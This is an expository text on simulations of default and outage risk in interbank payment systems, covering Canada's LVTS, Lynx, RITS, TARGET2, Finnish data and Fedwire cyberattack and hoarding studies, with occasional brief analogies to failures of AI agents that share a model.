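The study also gives an upper bound on what each bank could have lost on any day, whatever payments the failed banks had made. A bank's liability ended at its Tranche 2 collateral, so the bound is that collateral as a share of the bank's capital. It averaged 5.6%. For one small bank, called H in the study, it averaged 28.4% and once reached 64.8%. H's largest simulated loss that day was 9.3% of its capital, compared with 34.3% on another day when the bound was 62.2%. H had taken on nearly the same risk on both days, but the simulation alone would have made the first look much safer.

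Ball and Engert conclude that such losses could be significant for one or two small banks but would not threaten their solvency. Solvency is a weaker test than McVanel's, which was whether a bank would still meet its supervisor's capital requirement. A bank that lost 64.8% of its capital would be solvent, but it might fall below the capital requirement, and its supervisor might then have to intervene.

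### Collateral that fails with the bank

Both studies assumed that the survivors' collateral kept its value. Zhang and Hossfeld (2010) dropped this assumption in *Losses from Simulated Defaults in Canada’s Large Value Transfer System*. A bank could not pledge securities it had issued, but it could pledge bonds and short-term debt issued by other banks in the system. When one of those banks failed, the survivors had to contribute to its shortfall while part of their own collateral lost its value. A map of payments and credit limits would not show this exposure through collateral.

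Securities issued by other participants made up between 14% and 18% of all LVTS collateral, and four of Canada's six largest banks had issued most of them. The rules allowed a bank to take no more than 20% of its collateral from any one private issuer. But one bank, called I in the study, relied on other participants' securities for 52% of its collateral by spreading its holdings over eight to ten issuers.

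The data covered 253 days from May 2007 to April 2008, averaging about 21,615 payments worth C$185.3 billion a day. Zhang and Hossfeld simulated the failure of each of 14 banks on each day, which gave 3,542 single defaults. They timed each default for the moment when the bank's debt most exceeded its required collateral. If the collateral covered the debt all day, they chose a moment at random.

The simulation then removed all later payments to and from the failed bank, which changed how much money the survivors had during the afternoon. If a survivor could not fund a payment, the program queued it, and the survivor's later payments waited behind it until money came in. This is more realistic than a test in which survivors do not respond, but the simulated banks still paid whenever they could, whereas banks in New York held money back out of caution after Herstatt failed.

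The table compares the single defaults in the three studies. The contributions in the last row do not include any fall in the value of collateral.

| | McVanel | Ball and Engert | Zhang and Hossfeld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business days | 170 | 522 | 253 |
| Simulated defaults | 2,167 | 7,034 | 3,542 |
| Defaults with a shortfall | 1,026 | 3,373 | 1,846 |
| Average shortfall (C$ million) | 210 | 237 | 386 |
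| Largest shortfall (C$ billion) | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Largest contribution, as a share of the survivor's capital | about 33% | 34% | 17% |

To measure the hidden link, Zhang and Hossfeld assumed that a failed bank's securities became worthless at once. This roughly doubled the average loss per survivor, from C$28.3 million to C$55.3 million. Most banks could easily absorb the difference, but it was significant for bank I. In the case with the largest shortfall, bank I's contribution was 4.9% of its capital, and its total loss was 15.7%. When they also scaled up the holdings to imitate a limit of 50% per issuer instead of 20%, bank I's worst loss rose from 18.5% of its capital to 45.2%.

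Zhang and Hossfeld then checked whether a survivor would have enough collateral left to settle its own debts that evening:

*survivor's shortfall* = (*own net debit* + *contribution*) − (*collateral pledged* − *securities issued by the failed bank*)

Suppose Q, in the example above, has pledged C$72 million in collateral and ends the day C$35 million in debt. Its C$30 million contribution for X raises the total it owes to C$65 million, which its collateral covers. But if C$14 million of that collateral is X's bonds, only C$58 million is left, and Q is C$7 million short. It must then pledge more or default itself.

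Survivors fell short in this way 208 times, in fewer than 0.5% of possible cases. In more than three quarters of these, the survivor's own debts exceeded its collateral before it lost anything through the default. The simulation also left out the last half hour of the day, when banks with too little money borrow from banks with too much. Defaults would therefore probably have pushed survivors into difficulty far fewer than 208 times.

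AI agents that share a model have a similar weakness, because an agent checking another's work can fail for the same reason the work did.

### Two defaults on one day

The LVTS rules did not guarantee that the banks' collateral would cover two defaults. To find out how often it would, Zhang and Hossfeld simulated a second bank failing on the same day as the first, again at its own worst moment. They ran every pair in both orders, which gave 182 combinations a day and 46,046 double defaults in all.

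The two shortfalls together averaged C$796.1 million and reached C$5.04 billion in the worst case. The largest contribution by any survivor was 21% of its capital. Once the failed banks' securities had lost their value, the largest total loss was 34.7%, again at bank I.

The Bank of Canada had to add money under its guarantee in 1,595 of the 46,046 double defaults, or about 3.5%. The average payment was C$3.3 million across all double defaults, which works out to roughly C$95 million across those in which the Bank had to pay. The largest payment was C$1.06 billion. Including its ordinary contribution as a creditor, the Bank's worst total loss was about C$1.3 billion, as much as its net income for 2009.

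The 3.5% figure is the share of badly timed pairs in which the banks' collateral ran out, counting every pair equally, so it is not the probability that the Bank would have to pay. Banks that fail on the same day are likely to have something in common, such as similar loans, and whatever caused them to fail would probably weaken other banks too.

The study left out most of these wider effects. It valued the failed banks' securities at zero but kept all other banks' securities at full value. Zhang and Hossfeld acknowledge that a large bank's failure could also lower those prices, but argue the effect would be minor compared with the first default. They did not test this, and it matters because the same securities backed the survivors' own payments. The study also stopped after one round, so it does not show what would have happened if a survivor had been unable to find more collateral.

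Other assumptions probably made the results too pessimistic. Holders of a failed bank's bonds usually recover something, and the Bank of Canada already valued collateral below its market price to allow for losses. These margins might have offset a moderate fall in other banks' securities, but the study does not estimate how large a fall they could have absorbed.

### How many defaults to prepare for

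The LVTS could always cover the default of the bank with the largest possible debt, which is known as cover one. Cover two is enough to cover two such defaults at once. *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012), by the CPSS-IOSCO committees of central banks and securities regulators, sets out the international rules on both.

The CPSS-IOSCO (2012) rules set separate requirements for credit and liquidity. An important payment system must hold enough collateral to cover, with a high degree of confidence, its full credit exposure to each participant. It must also have enough cash or similar resources to settle on the same day if the participant whose default would leave the largest gap defaults in "extreme but plausible" market conditions. A participant and its affiliates count as one, since companies in the same group may well fail together.

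Central counterparties stand between the buyers and sellers in a market and take over the obligations of each to the other. Cover two, the requirement to prepare for two defaults, applies to those whose business is especially complex or that are systemically important in more than one country. Others need to cover only one default. National rules can differ, and a New Zealand standard published by RegAlert requires operators of payment systems to cover the two participants with the largest exposure.

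Both standards are based on the number of defaults, but the LVTS studies show that this number alone does not determine whether a system is safe. Collateral that appears to cover one default may be insufficient if the failed bank issued part of it. The 2012 rules therefore require low-risk collateral, limits on its concentration, and attention to wrong-way risk, the risk that collateral loses value just when a default makes it needed. Operators must run stress tests daily and review the tests' assumptions at least monthly.

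### What replaced the system

Canada replaced the LVTS with Lynx on 30 August 2021. According to the Bank of Canada's *An Overview of Lynx, Canada’s High-Value Payment System* (2022), the old technology needed replacing, and the authorities wanted stronger protection against default, in line with the international preference for real-time gross settlement.

Loss sharing ended with the move to Lynx. Lynx is a gross settlement system, so the sending bank must fund each payment in full, borrowing from the Bank of Canada against collateral if necessary. Banks no longer grant each other credit limits, surviving banks owe nothing when another bank fails, and the Bank of Canada no longer guarantees settlement. Surviving banks still share losses in the ACSS.

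The risk that collateral loses value now falls on the Bank of Canada. If a bank cannot repay its loan, the Bank of Canada sells the securities the bank pledged and bears the loss if they sell for less than the bank owes. It protects itself by valuing the securities below market price and limiting how much may come from any one issuer.

Banks need more money under gross settlement, which gives them a reason to delay payments. Lynx reduces this need by queuing less urgent payments and periodically settling groups of them that offset each other. Payments Canada, which operates Lynx, concludes in its *Lynx Disclosure* (2025) that there can be no financial default in the system because banks have no credit exposure to each other there. A bank can still lack the money for all its payments on a given day, or for an urgent payment when it is due.

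## When a bank can receive payments but not send them: outage tests in gross settlement systems

In a gross settlement system such as Lynx, a bank can harm the others without defaulting. If its computers fail, it may be unable to send payments while its account at the central bank still accepts them. The other banks keep paying it, often because they have not noticed the problem, and the money builds up in that account, which economists call a liquidity sink. The bank with the outage may be solvent and have more money than usual, but the others run short of cash.

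### How the money gets trapped

Suppose that Shen's three banks make the same four payments as before, but in a gross settlement system without central bank credit. Ash starts the day with $16 million, Birch with $2 million and Cedar with $10 million. On a normal day their balances develop as follows, in millions of dollars:

| | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | 16 | 2 | 10 |
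| Ash pays Cedar 10 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Cedar pays Ash 20 | 26 | 2 | 0 |
| Ash pays Birch 15 | 11 | 17 | 0 |
| Birch pays Ash 10 | 21 | 7 | 0 |

Suppose Cedar's computers fail just after the first payment. Cedar has $20 million that it cannot send, which is the direct effect of the outage. Ash has $6 million left, too little to pay Birch $15 million, and Birch has $2 million, too little to pay Ash $10 million. These two failed payments, $25 million in total, are the systemic effect, because they are between banks whose computers work.

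Ash and Birch could have avoided this if Ash had heard of the outage in time and held back its $10 million. Ash could then have paid Birch, and Birch could have paid Ash. The system could also have prevented the problem by settling their two payments at the same moment. Ash would then have needed only the $5 million difference, which it still had after paying Cedar.

A stalled AI agent would not drain the others like this, because an agent keeps the information it sends. The others would lose only what the stalled agent should have sent them, which corresponds to the direct effect.

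### The Bank of Finland simulator

Because these systems handle thousands of payments a day, working out which ones an outage would block requires software. Many central banks use a simulator from the Bank of Finland. *Simulating interbank payment and securities settlement mechanisms with the BoF-PSS2 simulator* (Leinonen and Soramäki, 2003) describes its second version. More than 80 institutions have received the simulator, according to the Bank of Finland's *Payment and Settlement System Simulator* page.

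The user supplies four kinds of input:

- records of past payments, with the sender, receiver, amount and time of each
- the balance in each bank's account at the start of the day
- limits on how much each bank may borrow from the central bank during the day, and on how much banks may owe each other
- the system's opening hours and its rules for settling and queuing payments

The Bank of Finland's *User Manual BOF-PSS3* (2024) explains how the current version of the simulator replays a day of payments. The program processes all payments and credit limit changes one by one in order of time. A payment that the sender cannot fund typically joins a queue, and the program tries it again when a balance or a credit limit changes. At closing time the user can delete the payments still in the queue, carry them over to the next day, or force them through and let accounts go negative. Forcing them through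 shows the minimum amount of money the banks would have needed.

To simulate an outage, the user first runs the day's payments unchanged as a benchmark. The user then runs them again, leaving out the affected bank's outgoing payments or entering them later, and keeping everything else the same. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the outage.

The program records when each payment settled, which payments never did, how long the queues were and how much money each bank used. One common summary is the delay indicator:

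*delay* = Σ *v*<sub>i</sub> (*settlement time*<sub>i</sub> − *entry time*<sub>i</sub>) ÷ Σ *v*<sub>i</sub> (*closing time* − *entry time*<sub>i</sub>)

where *v*<sub>i</sub> is the value of payment *i*. The indicator is 0 if every payment settles at once and 1 if every payment waits until closing time or never settles.

### Queues that offset payments: Australia

*Payment System Design and Participant Operational Disruptions* (Clarke and Hancock 2012) used the simulator to find which system design best withstands an outage. Its data came from ten business days in early 2008 in RITS, Australia's gross settlement system. Banks settled an average of A$191 billion a day with about A$15 billion of liquidity, so each dollar was used about 13 times a day on average. A dollar trapped in the morning would therefore be unavailable for many later payments.

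Clarke and Hancock replayed the same days under five designs:

- a pure gross settlement system, without a queue
- a system with a central queue
- a queue with offsetting, which looks for up to ten payments in the opposite direction between the same two banks and tries to settle them all together
- a queue with sub-limits, which let a bank reserve part of its balance for payments it marks as priority
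- a queue with both features, as in the real RITS

Offsetting is the remedy that would have rescued Ash and Birch. In 2011, it settled about 30% of the value of payments in RITS.

For each day, Clarke and Hancock chose the bank and the morning hour at which an outage could trap the most money. They calculated this amount as the bank's balance, plus the payments due to it over the next two hours, minus its own payments already in the queue. The outage lasted until the end of the day. The other banks stopped paying the affected bank after ten minutes, after two hours, or never.

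When none of the other banks reacted, more than 40% of the value of payments between them failed to settle in the designs without offsetting. When they reacted within ten minutes, the share was between 8% and 12%, depending on the design.

Offsetting helped most when the other banks were slow to react to the outage. Compared with a plain queue, it reduced the share of payments left unsettled by 2 percentage points when they reacted after ten minutes, 7 points when they reacted after two hours and 14 points when they didn't react at all. It barely changed the amount of money trapped at the bank with the outage, as Clarke and Hancock also found. Offsetting works by letting the other banks settle more payments with the money they have left.

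Sub-limits slow the flow of money into the trap, which helps only if somebody reacts in the extra time. With a two-hour reaction, they cut the unsettled share by 6 percentage points and the trapped sum by A$2 billion. If nobody reacted, the banks released their reserves at the end of the day, the waiting payments to the stricken bank settled, and the trap became about as large as without sub-limits. In the design with sub-limits alone, the unsettled share rose by 2 to 7 percentage points when banks knew of the outage but kept their reserves locked, because they could not use that money to pay each other.

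Combining both features worked best. With a two-hour reaction, this reduced the unsettled share by 12 points compared with a plain queue, and the share stayed between 6% and 14% on all ten days.

The system with a plain queue did slightly worse than the system without one, but this is probably an artefact of the method. A queue helps because payments that the stricken bank submitted before the outage can still settle. Clarke and Hancock timed the outages to trap the most liquidity, and the stricken bank tends to have few payments waiting at those times.

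Banks might also respond to offsetting by keeping less money in the system, since they need less on an ordinary day. Clarke and Hancock repeated the tests with 30% less liquidity in the designs with offsetting. Offsetting alone then gave no benefit with a ten-minute reaction time, and less benefit than sub-limits alone with a two-hour reaction time. Combining the two remained the best design, although its unsettled share rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. A feature that reduces the liquidity banks need on ordinary days can therefore help less in an outage if banks respond by holding less.

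### A smaller cushion for every bank: TARGET2

The effect of an outage depends on how much spare money the other banks have. In *Stress-Testing of liquidity risk in TARGET2* (2017), central bank economists tested what happens when banks have less to spare, by simulating a sudden fall in the value of the collateral against which they borrow during the day. TARGET2 was then the euro area's gross settlement system, and it settled an average of €1,835 billion a day in 2015. The study shows how payments settle when many banks can borrow less at once, but it does not show the effect of an outage, because no bank suffered one in the simulation.

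The group replayed 20 to 25 business days in each autumn from 2008 to 2013, and cut collateral values by 30%, 50% or 70%.

| Fall in collateral values | Average share of value unsettled | Average amount unsettled (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.3% | 143 |
| 50% | 8.2% | 184 |
| 70% | 10.6% | 238 |

On the worst day, 17.3% of the value failed to settle, so between 80% and 90% of turnover would still have settled after a 70% fall.

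This is less surprising than it sounds, because a 70% fall in collateral values reduces only the credit that banks can get from the central bank. They also pay from their own balances and from the payments they receive. In the undisturbed replay for 2013, they used central bank credit for less than a fifth of payments by value. Central banks had also put unusually large amounts of money into the banking system during those years. The same shock might do more damage when banks have smaller balances.

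The unsettled payments were also concentrated, with fifteen participants accounting for about 65% of their value. Half of the affected participants had only one unsettled payment during the day. A single participant with a few very large payments raised the delay indicator for the worst 2010 scenario from 0.053 to 0.083.

Batches made the damage worse. Other financial systems, such as those that settle securities trades, make their final payments through TARGET2, and some submit them in batches that settle completely or not at all. If one bank is slightly short of money, every payment in the batch fails. Payments from these other systems made up about a quarter of normal traffic by value from 2009, but on average more than half of what failed to settle.

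### Each bank's exposure to each other bank: Finland

A system-wide percentage can hide a serious problem at one bank, so Laine and Korpinen (2021), in *Measuring counterparty risk in FMIs*, measured how much extra money each participant would need if another stopped sending payments. They used data from the Finnish part of TARGET2 for 16 business days in April 2020. For each day, they simulated an outage at each of 19 participants by removing all of its outgoing payments, for a total of 304 outages.

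Their main measure, the maximum liquidity deterioration, is the extra money a bank would need to make all its payments and still end the day with its usual balance:

*maximum* = (*normal closing balance* − *closing balance in the outage*) + *its own additional unsettled payments*

This assumes that the other surviving banks stay stuck. The minimum assumes that they find money elsewhere and pay after all:

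*minimum* = *maximum* − *unsettled payments due from other surviving banks*

The results for Cedar's outage, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Normal closing balance | Closing balance in the outage | Own unsettled payments | Maximum | Due from the other survivor | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 21 | 6 | 15 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Birch | 7 | 2 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Ash's minimum is the $20 million that Cedar did not send. Birch expected nothing from Cedar, so it would need no extra money if Ash could pay. If Ash cannot pay, Birch needs $15 million. The difference between the two measures is the part of a bank's shortfall that comes from contagion.

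In 99% of cases, the surviving Finnish participant still made all its payments, but in 0.3% it left between €5 billion and €11 billion of its own payments unsettled. Laine and Korpinen appear to count each survivor separately, so more than 1% of outages may have blocked at least one survivor's payments.

The number is low mainly because the banks had far more money than they needed. Most could have settled every payment immediately with less than 40% of the money available to them in the system.

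Laine and Korpinen then compared the maximum deterioration with each banking group's high-quality liquid assets, meaning cash and securities it can quickly turn into cash. Eleven groups reported these figures. The extra money needed was up to 20% of these assets in about 6% of cases, and between 20% and 58% in 0.35% of cases. A bank could lose more than half its liquid assets in this way without missing a payment, and a test that counted only unsettled payments would not detect this.

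As in Northcott's Canadian test, a participant's size was a poor guide to the exposures its outage could cause. A small or medium-sized participant could cause large exposures if it passed on payments for others or dealt heavily with one bank. In one case, a participant's outage deprived another of all the money it had available in the system.

### Attacks on banks and on the systems they share

In *Using Simulations for Cyber Stress Testing Exercises*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Khiaonarong, Korpinen and Islam (2025) applied the simulator to cyberattacks. They replayed the 8.76 million transactions from February 2024 in TARGET2's successor and reported the results for participants that connect through the Bank of Finland. One simulated attack stopped the largest bank from sending payments. Another hit a computing firm that the five largest banks relied on, so none of the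 five could send payments. The other two hit the payment system itself and a system that settles foreign exchange trades.

| Target | Change to the payment records | Average unsettled per day (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.2 |
| Largest bank | removes payments from the bank after 2 p.m. and to it after 4 p.m. | 190.6 |
| Shared service provider | removes payments from the five largest banks after 2 p.m. | 2,676.5 |
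| Payment system | holds payments from 2.30 a.m. onwards until 12.30 p.m. | 0.2 |
| Foreign exchange system | holds payments involving it from 7 a.m. onwards until noon | 0.4 |

The attack on the service provider left 14 times as much in payments unsettled as the attack on one bank. This is a common-cause failure, and a test that stopped one bank at a time from sending payments would have missed it. AI agents that run on the same model would likewise need a test in which they all fail together.

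Almost all of the unsettled value was in the payments the researchers had removed. There was practically no contagion, because the other banks had enough money to make their own payments. The only exception was one day in the foreign exchange scenario, when about €4 million of further payments failed.

Khiaonarong and colleagues conclude that attacks on a major bank or a shared provider are more serious than attacks on a central payment system, where queues and offsetting allow a quick recovery. But as they acknowledge, this ranking depends largely on the scenarios. In the first two attacks the payments disappear for good, while in the other two they are only late. The simulated attack on the payment system was also milder than the one described. In the written scenario, the system resumes after closing time and works until midnight, but in the simulation payments resumed at 12.30 p.m., leaving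 the whole afternoon to settle them. The results show that the system could work through such a backlog without getting stuck, but they do not show that an attack on the payment system is less dangerous than an attack on a bank.

### Who fails, when, and for how long

The outage tests differ in three main choices:

| Test | Who goes silent | When | When the others stop paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and Hancock, comparison of designs | the bank that could trap the most money | the worst morning hour until closing | after 10 minutes, after 2 hours or never |
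| Clarke and Hancock, comparison of banks | each of the 15 largest | from 9.15 a.m., noon or 3 p.m. | after 2 hours |
| Laine and Korpinen | each of 19 participants | all day | never |
| Khiaonarong and colleagues, one bank | the largest bank | from 2 p.m. until closing | after 2 hours |
| Khiaonarong and colleagues, provider | the five largest banks | from 2 p.m. until closing | never |

These choices help explain why the Australian outages blocked so many payments and the Finnish ones so few. In their comparison of banks, Clarke and Hancock found that outages at 9.15 a.m. usually did the most damage, because most of the day's payments were still to come. Outages at noon had similar effects to outages at 3 p.m. An outage late in the day did less harm if the affected bank usually sent its payments early. Khiaonarong and colleagues started their bank outages at 2 p.m., when the banks had already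 made many of their payments.

The amount of spare money also matters, because banks that rely more on incoming payments to fund their own are more exposed when those payments stop. In the Australian sample, each dollar was used for about 13 payments a day, whereas each euro in TARGET2 was never used for more than about seven.

Backup procedures can shorten an outage or prevent its effects. In their review of earlier studies, Khiaonarong and colleagues report that contagion in Austria's system was low if the affected bank could still send its payments by other means, such as telephone or messenger. In a Hungarian study, a very high proportion of payments failed when an outage lasted all day without an effective backup.

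The most uncertain choice is how soon the other banks stop paying the affected bank, since they first have to notice the outage. Clarke and Hancock chose two hours for some tests because anecdotal evidence suggested that Australian banks took about that long. *A liquidity black hole* (Heijmans and van der Woerd, 2025) examined how quickly the operator of TARGET2 could detect an outage from payment records alone, by looking for gaps between a bank's payments that were unusually long for that bank at that hour. Large banks pay so often that a ten-minute gap can be a warning sign, but for smaller banks it may take more than 30 minutes before a gap looks suspicious. It is therefore realistic to assume that other banks react within ten minutes only if the outage is at one of the largest banks and the warning reaches the others at once.

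Heijmans and van der Woerd found that an outage at a large bank could reach their high-risk level within 30 minutes, while outages at small banks rarely reached it at all. One part of their risk score counts the banks that would normally receive at least 15% of their daily incoming money from the bank with the outage. The threshold comes from the most efficient use of money observed in TARGET2, when each euro settled 6.71 euros of payments. At that rate, a bank needs an amount equal to about 15% of the payments it receives (1 ÷ 6.71) to make all its own payments, so they assume that a bank missing this much can no longer pay. This rule applies one average to every bank, but a bank with a large balance could lose more than 15% and still pay, and a bank with almost no balance might be unable to pay after losing less.

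### What a replay of past payments cannot show

A simulation tests only the scenarios its user chooses. Leinonen and Soramäki point out that it compares "what if" cases one at a time, so a better system design may remain undiscovered. Dangers can be missed in the same way, since a test that stops one bank at a time from sending payments does not show what would happen if two failed together.

A replay also covers only part of a bank's business. Laine and Korpinen note that a bank that loses incoming payments in TARGET2 may also lose them in other systems and currencies on the same day, and that lenders may then withdraw. The bank would have to cover all of these shortfalls with the same liquid assets.

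The outage tests assume that payments are missing or late, but an attacker could instead send false ones. In the service provider scenario, criminals manipulate payment data, but the simulation only removes payments. Khiaonarong and colleagues list unauthorised changes to payments as a subject for future work. This gap would matter more for AI agents, because an agent is more likely to pass on a wrong result than to send nothing.

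The main limitation of a replay is that banks send the same payments as on the original day. During a real outage, they might delay payments, borrow more or ask others to pay early. Clarke and Hancock let the other banks stop paying the stricken bank, but all at the same fixed time. A study they cite by Merrouche and Schanz, however, found that payments to a stricken bank in the UK system fell for about an hour and then rose slightly. The Bank of Finland simulator can include rules for such behaviour, but researchers have to choose the rules. When the TARGET2 group tried one simple rule, it either made no difference or made the results worse.

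## When other banks hold back payments: the Fedwire cyberattack study and real disruptions

In *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, Upper (2011) reviews simulations of defaults on loans between banks and considers the simulated banks' fixed behaviour a more fundamental problem than poor data or badly chosen scenarios. The objection applies equally to simulations of payments.

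Assuming that banks' behaviour stays fixed is realistic if a failure surprises everyone, which rarely happens. Other banks usually see trouble coming and cut credit lines or refuse to renew loans. These steps protect them, so a simulation based on old data may overstate their losses. But the same steps also deprive the troubled bank of money and may cause the failure the others feared.

Upper's example is Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that failed in September 2008. The cost of insuring its debt had been rising for months, and borrowing had become increasingly difficult. No major institution collapsed because of direct losses on Lehman, although government support may have prevented such collapses. The financial system still seized up because nobody knew who would fail next. Upper doubts that the best simulations of the time could have predicted this, since they included losses on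 loans but not the fear of losses.

### Holding back from one bank or from all of them

Ledrut (2007), in *Simulating retaliation in payment systems*, examined whether banks can limit their exposure by stopping payments to a failing participant. Ledrut simulated outages at one of the largest participants in the Dutch payment system, starting at different times of day and lasting until closing. Ledrut measured the damage as the extra money the other banks would need to settle their payments, which they would have to borrow overnight from the market or the central bank.

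Refusing to pay one stricken bank keeps money available for the other banks, but refusing to pay any bank deprives them of it. Suppose Cedar's computers fail before the day's first payment and Ash hears of it at once. Ash has $16 million and owes Birch $15 million, while Birch has $2 million and owes Ash $10 million.

| Ash's reaction | Settled between Ash and Birch ($ million) | Ash's closing balance ($ million) | Birch's closing balance ($ million) |
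|---|---|---|---|
| Stops paying Cedar only | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Stops paying everyone | 0 | 16 | 2 |

In the second case, Ash has enough money to pay Birch but chooses to keep it, which economists call liquidity hoarding. The amount that fails to settle is $25 million, the same as when Ash's money got stuck at Cedar.

Ash might hold back payments because it doesn't know which bank is in trouble. To Ash, a bank that cannot pay looks the same as one that is hoarding. Birch, which receives nothing from Ash, may then suspect Ash.

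### An attack on one of the five most active banks

In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) first simulated a cyberattack in which other banks did not change their behaviour, then added hoarding, in which banks hold back payments. They used Fedwire payments from every day of 2018, which averaged about $2.85 trillion a day, and each bank's end-of-day reserves (the money it held at the Federal Reserve). The five most active banks sent close to half of all payments.

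In the basic scenario, one of these five banks can receive payments but cannot send any for a whole day. All other banks pay as they did on the original day. A bank counts as impaired if its reserves at the end of the day fall below a threshold:

*threshold* = *average balance over the previous 30 days* − 2 × *standard deviation of that balance*

The standard deviation measures how much the balance usually varies. If a bank normally ends the day with $10 billion and the standard deviation is $1 billion, its threshold is $8 billion. If it then doesn't receive $3 billion in payments from the attacked bank, it ends the day with $7 billion and counts as impaired.

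On average, an attack impaired 6% of the other institutions, but they held 38% of bank assets. In the journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (2022), the average share of assets is 31%. Most of the affected assets belonged to other very large banks, because the biggest banks pay each other such large sums.

The American test measures something different from the Finnish one, which is partly why its figures seem far more alarming than the Finnish results, where the surviving participant still made all its payments in 99% of cases. The bank with $7 billion left is impaired by the American definition, although it has missed no payment and can still send billions. US banks also had unusually large reserves in 2018, between about $1.8 trillion and $2.3 trillion, so each dollar of reserves had to fund only about $1.50 of payments a day. The 38% is therefore best read as the share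 of the banking system that would have ended the day with unusually low reserves.

A longer attack would do more damage. If institutions did not change their behaviour and nobody intervened, an average of 37% of them would have a negative balance by the fifth day. Restoring all impaired banks to their thresholds would take $122 billion on the first day and $1 trillion on the fifth.

An attacker could also do more damage by choosing the day. Attacks at times of the year when payments are known to be heavy had about 11% more impact than attacks on an average day. The increase was about 25% on days when the targeted bank itself made large payments, and 63% on the worst day for each bank. A test that reports only an average day therefore understates the danger from an attacker who knows the payment records.

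### Starting from the damage

Eisenbach and colleagues also ran a reverse stress test. They started with an outcome, impairment of at least one of the top five banks, and searched for the smallest group of lesser banks whose simultaneous failure to pay would cause it. The table gives the number of days, out of 250, on which such a group existed.

| Assets of the banks attacked | US banks only | Including branches of foreign banks |
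|---|---|---|
| Under $10 billion | 23 | 180 |
| $10 billion to $50 billion | 101 | 250 |

Among US banks with under $10 billion in assets, an average of 24 had to fail together to have this effect, on the days when they could have it. When foreign banks' branches were included, a single institution in the larger size group was usually enough. Such branches may have few assets in the United States but send very large payments. As in the Canadian and Finnish tests, a bank's size was a poor guide to how much disruption its failure could cause.

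In the researchers' simulation, stopping all clients of one data and systems provider from paying impaired 60% of the banking system by assets on average. That figure appears to include the clients themselves. The researchers also estimated that if CHIPS broke down and banks moved its payments to Fedwire, they would lose the benefit of CHIPS's netting and have to make additional payments worth about three times their reserves.

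### When the others hoard

To add behaviour, Eisenbach and colleagues gave every bank the same rule. A bank stops paying for the rest of the day as soon as

*payments sent so far* − *payments received so far* ≥ *the largest such gap it had in 2018*

Suppose a bank's largest gap in 2018 was $4 billion, and on an ordinary afternoon it has sent $3 billion more than it has received. If the attacked bank fails to send it $1.5 billion, the gap reaches $4.5 billion and the bank stops paying. The gaps of the banks expecting its payments then widen, and some of those banks stop paying too. In the simulation, the number of hoarding banks grew throughout the day, and faster in the afternoon, when banks normally make more payments.

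Hoarding increased the impact on the network by only about 1%. A bank that hoards protects its own balance while reducing the balances of others, so the two effects largely offset each other in a measure based on balances.

The harm lay in the payments that banks did not make. These came to between 5% and 35% of the day's payments by value, or one to eleven times daily US GDP. The multiples of GDP are so large because Fedwire carries about 35 times daily GDP on an ordinary day. Most of the missing payments were the attacked bank's own. The hoarding banks held back about 0.75 times daily GDP on average, or roughly $60 billion, which is 2% of normal traffic. Even so, some of those payments would have been firms paying suppliers or banks repaying loans.

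The rule makes banks fairly slow to stop paying, since they wait until their position is as bad as at any moment that year, but once they stop they do not resume that day, even if money arrives. Real banks might panic and stop earlier, particularly if the attackers announced what they had done, or they might telephone each other and start paying again. The simulation also let institutions outside the sample, which accounted for about a quarter of payments, continue as normal. According to *Disruptions in large value payment systems*, there is little evidence on how banks behave under such extreme stress, because it is rare. The results therefore show the effect of one plausible rule, and a different rule could produce much more or much less hoarding.

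### Why corrupted data are worse than missing payments

In the simulated attack, the bank stops sending payments. Eisenbach and colleagues distinguish this loss of availability from a loss of integrity, in which an attacker alters the bank's records, such as customers' balances or lists of trades.

A bank with altered records may still be able to send payments, but it no longer knows which payments are right. Fedwire payments are final, so it cannot simply take back a wrong one. The bank would probably stop paying, which is why the simulation treats both kinds of attack alike. Recovery differs, however, because a bank can resume after an outage once its computers work again, but after corruption it must first rebuild its records and compare them with those of customers and other banks. Disputes over who owns what may end up in court.

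Corruption can also go unnoticed for a long time. Once one bank discovers it, others may not know whether their own records are sound, which gives them another reason to hoard. A central bank can lend the missing money, but the borrower still has to work out which customers should receive it.

If disputed payments never arrived, a shortage of cash could also become a loss. Eisenbach and colleagues compared the missing money with the capital of the impaired banks. For the bank at the 95th percentile, where only 5% of impaired banks fared worse, the missing money equalled 37% of Tier 1 capital.

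Restarting a faulty AI agent likewise does not correct the output it has already passed on, and someone has to find out which later results depend on that output.

### The same attack in a crisis

The estimated impact of an attack is also greater when financial markets are under stress. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, repeated the test for 2020, when the start of the COVID-19 pandemic caused turmoil in financial markets. In late February and early March, the impact of an attack on a top-five bank was about 50% greater than in the rest of the year. In the hoarding scenario, the value of payments not made was nearly three times as high in March as in other months.

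Banks send more payments in turbulent markets because investors trade more. From February to April 2020, the daily value of Fedwire payments had a correlation of 0.87 with the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to move. The share of payments sent by the five most active banks also rose by about 3 percentage points. An attack on one of them would therefore have cut off more money when other banks were already short of it.

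The simulated impact began to fall in the second week of March, when the Federal Reserve put large sums into the banking system. The Fed was trying to calm markets, but the added reserves also made banks less likely to fall below a given threshold when payments failed to arrive. The timing alone does not prove that the reserves caused the whole improvement.

### Two disruptions that needed Federal Reserve money

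The Bank of New York handled trades in US government bonds for securities dealers. In November 1985, a software failure stopped it from delivering bonds to their buyers, so it could not collect the money for them. Bonds kept arriving, and the payment for each delivery left the bank's account automatically. By the end of the day, the bank was short of more than $20 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it the money overnight against collateral, and the bank repaid the loan the next day, after repairing the software.

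This was the reverse of a liquidity sink, because the sellers of the bonds received their money while the affected bank ran out. A simulation that only removed a bank's outgoing payments would not have produced this shortage, which came from the link between bond deliveries and payments. The loan confined the problem to one bank for the day or so it lasted.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 affected many banks at once by damaging buildings and communications in lower Manhattan, and some banks could not send payments. According to Money and Banking's *Cyber risk, financial stability and the payments system*, money got stuck at banks that had closed. Eisenbach and colleagues recount from earlier research that coordination between banks then broke down. When some banks stopped sending payments, others had reason to delay their own.

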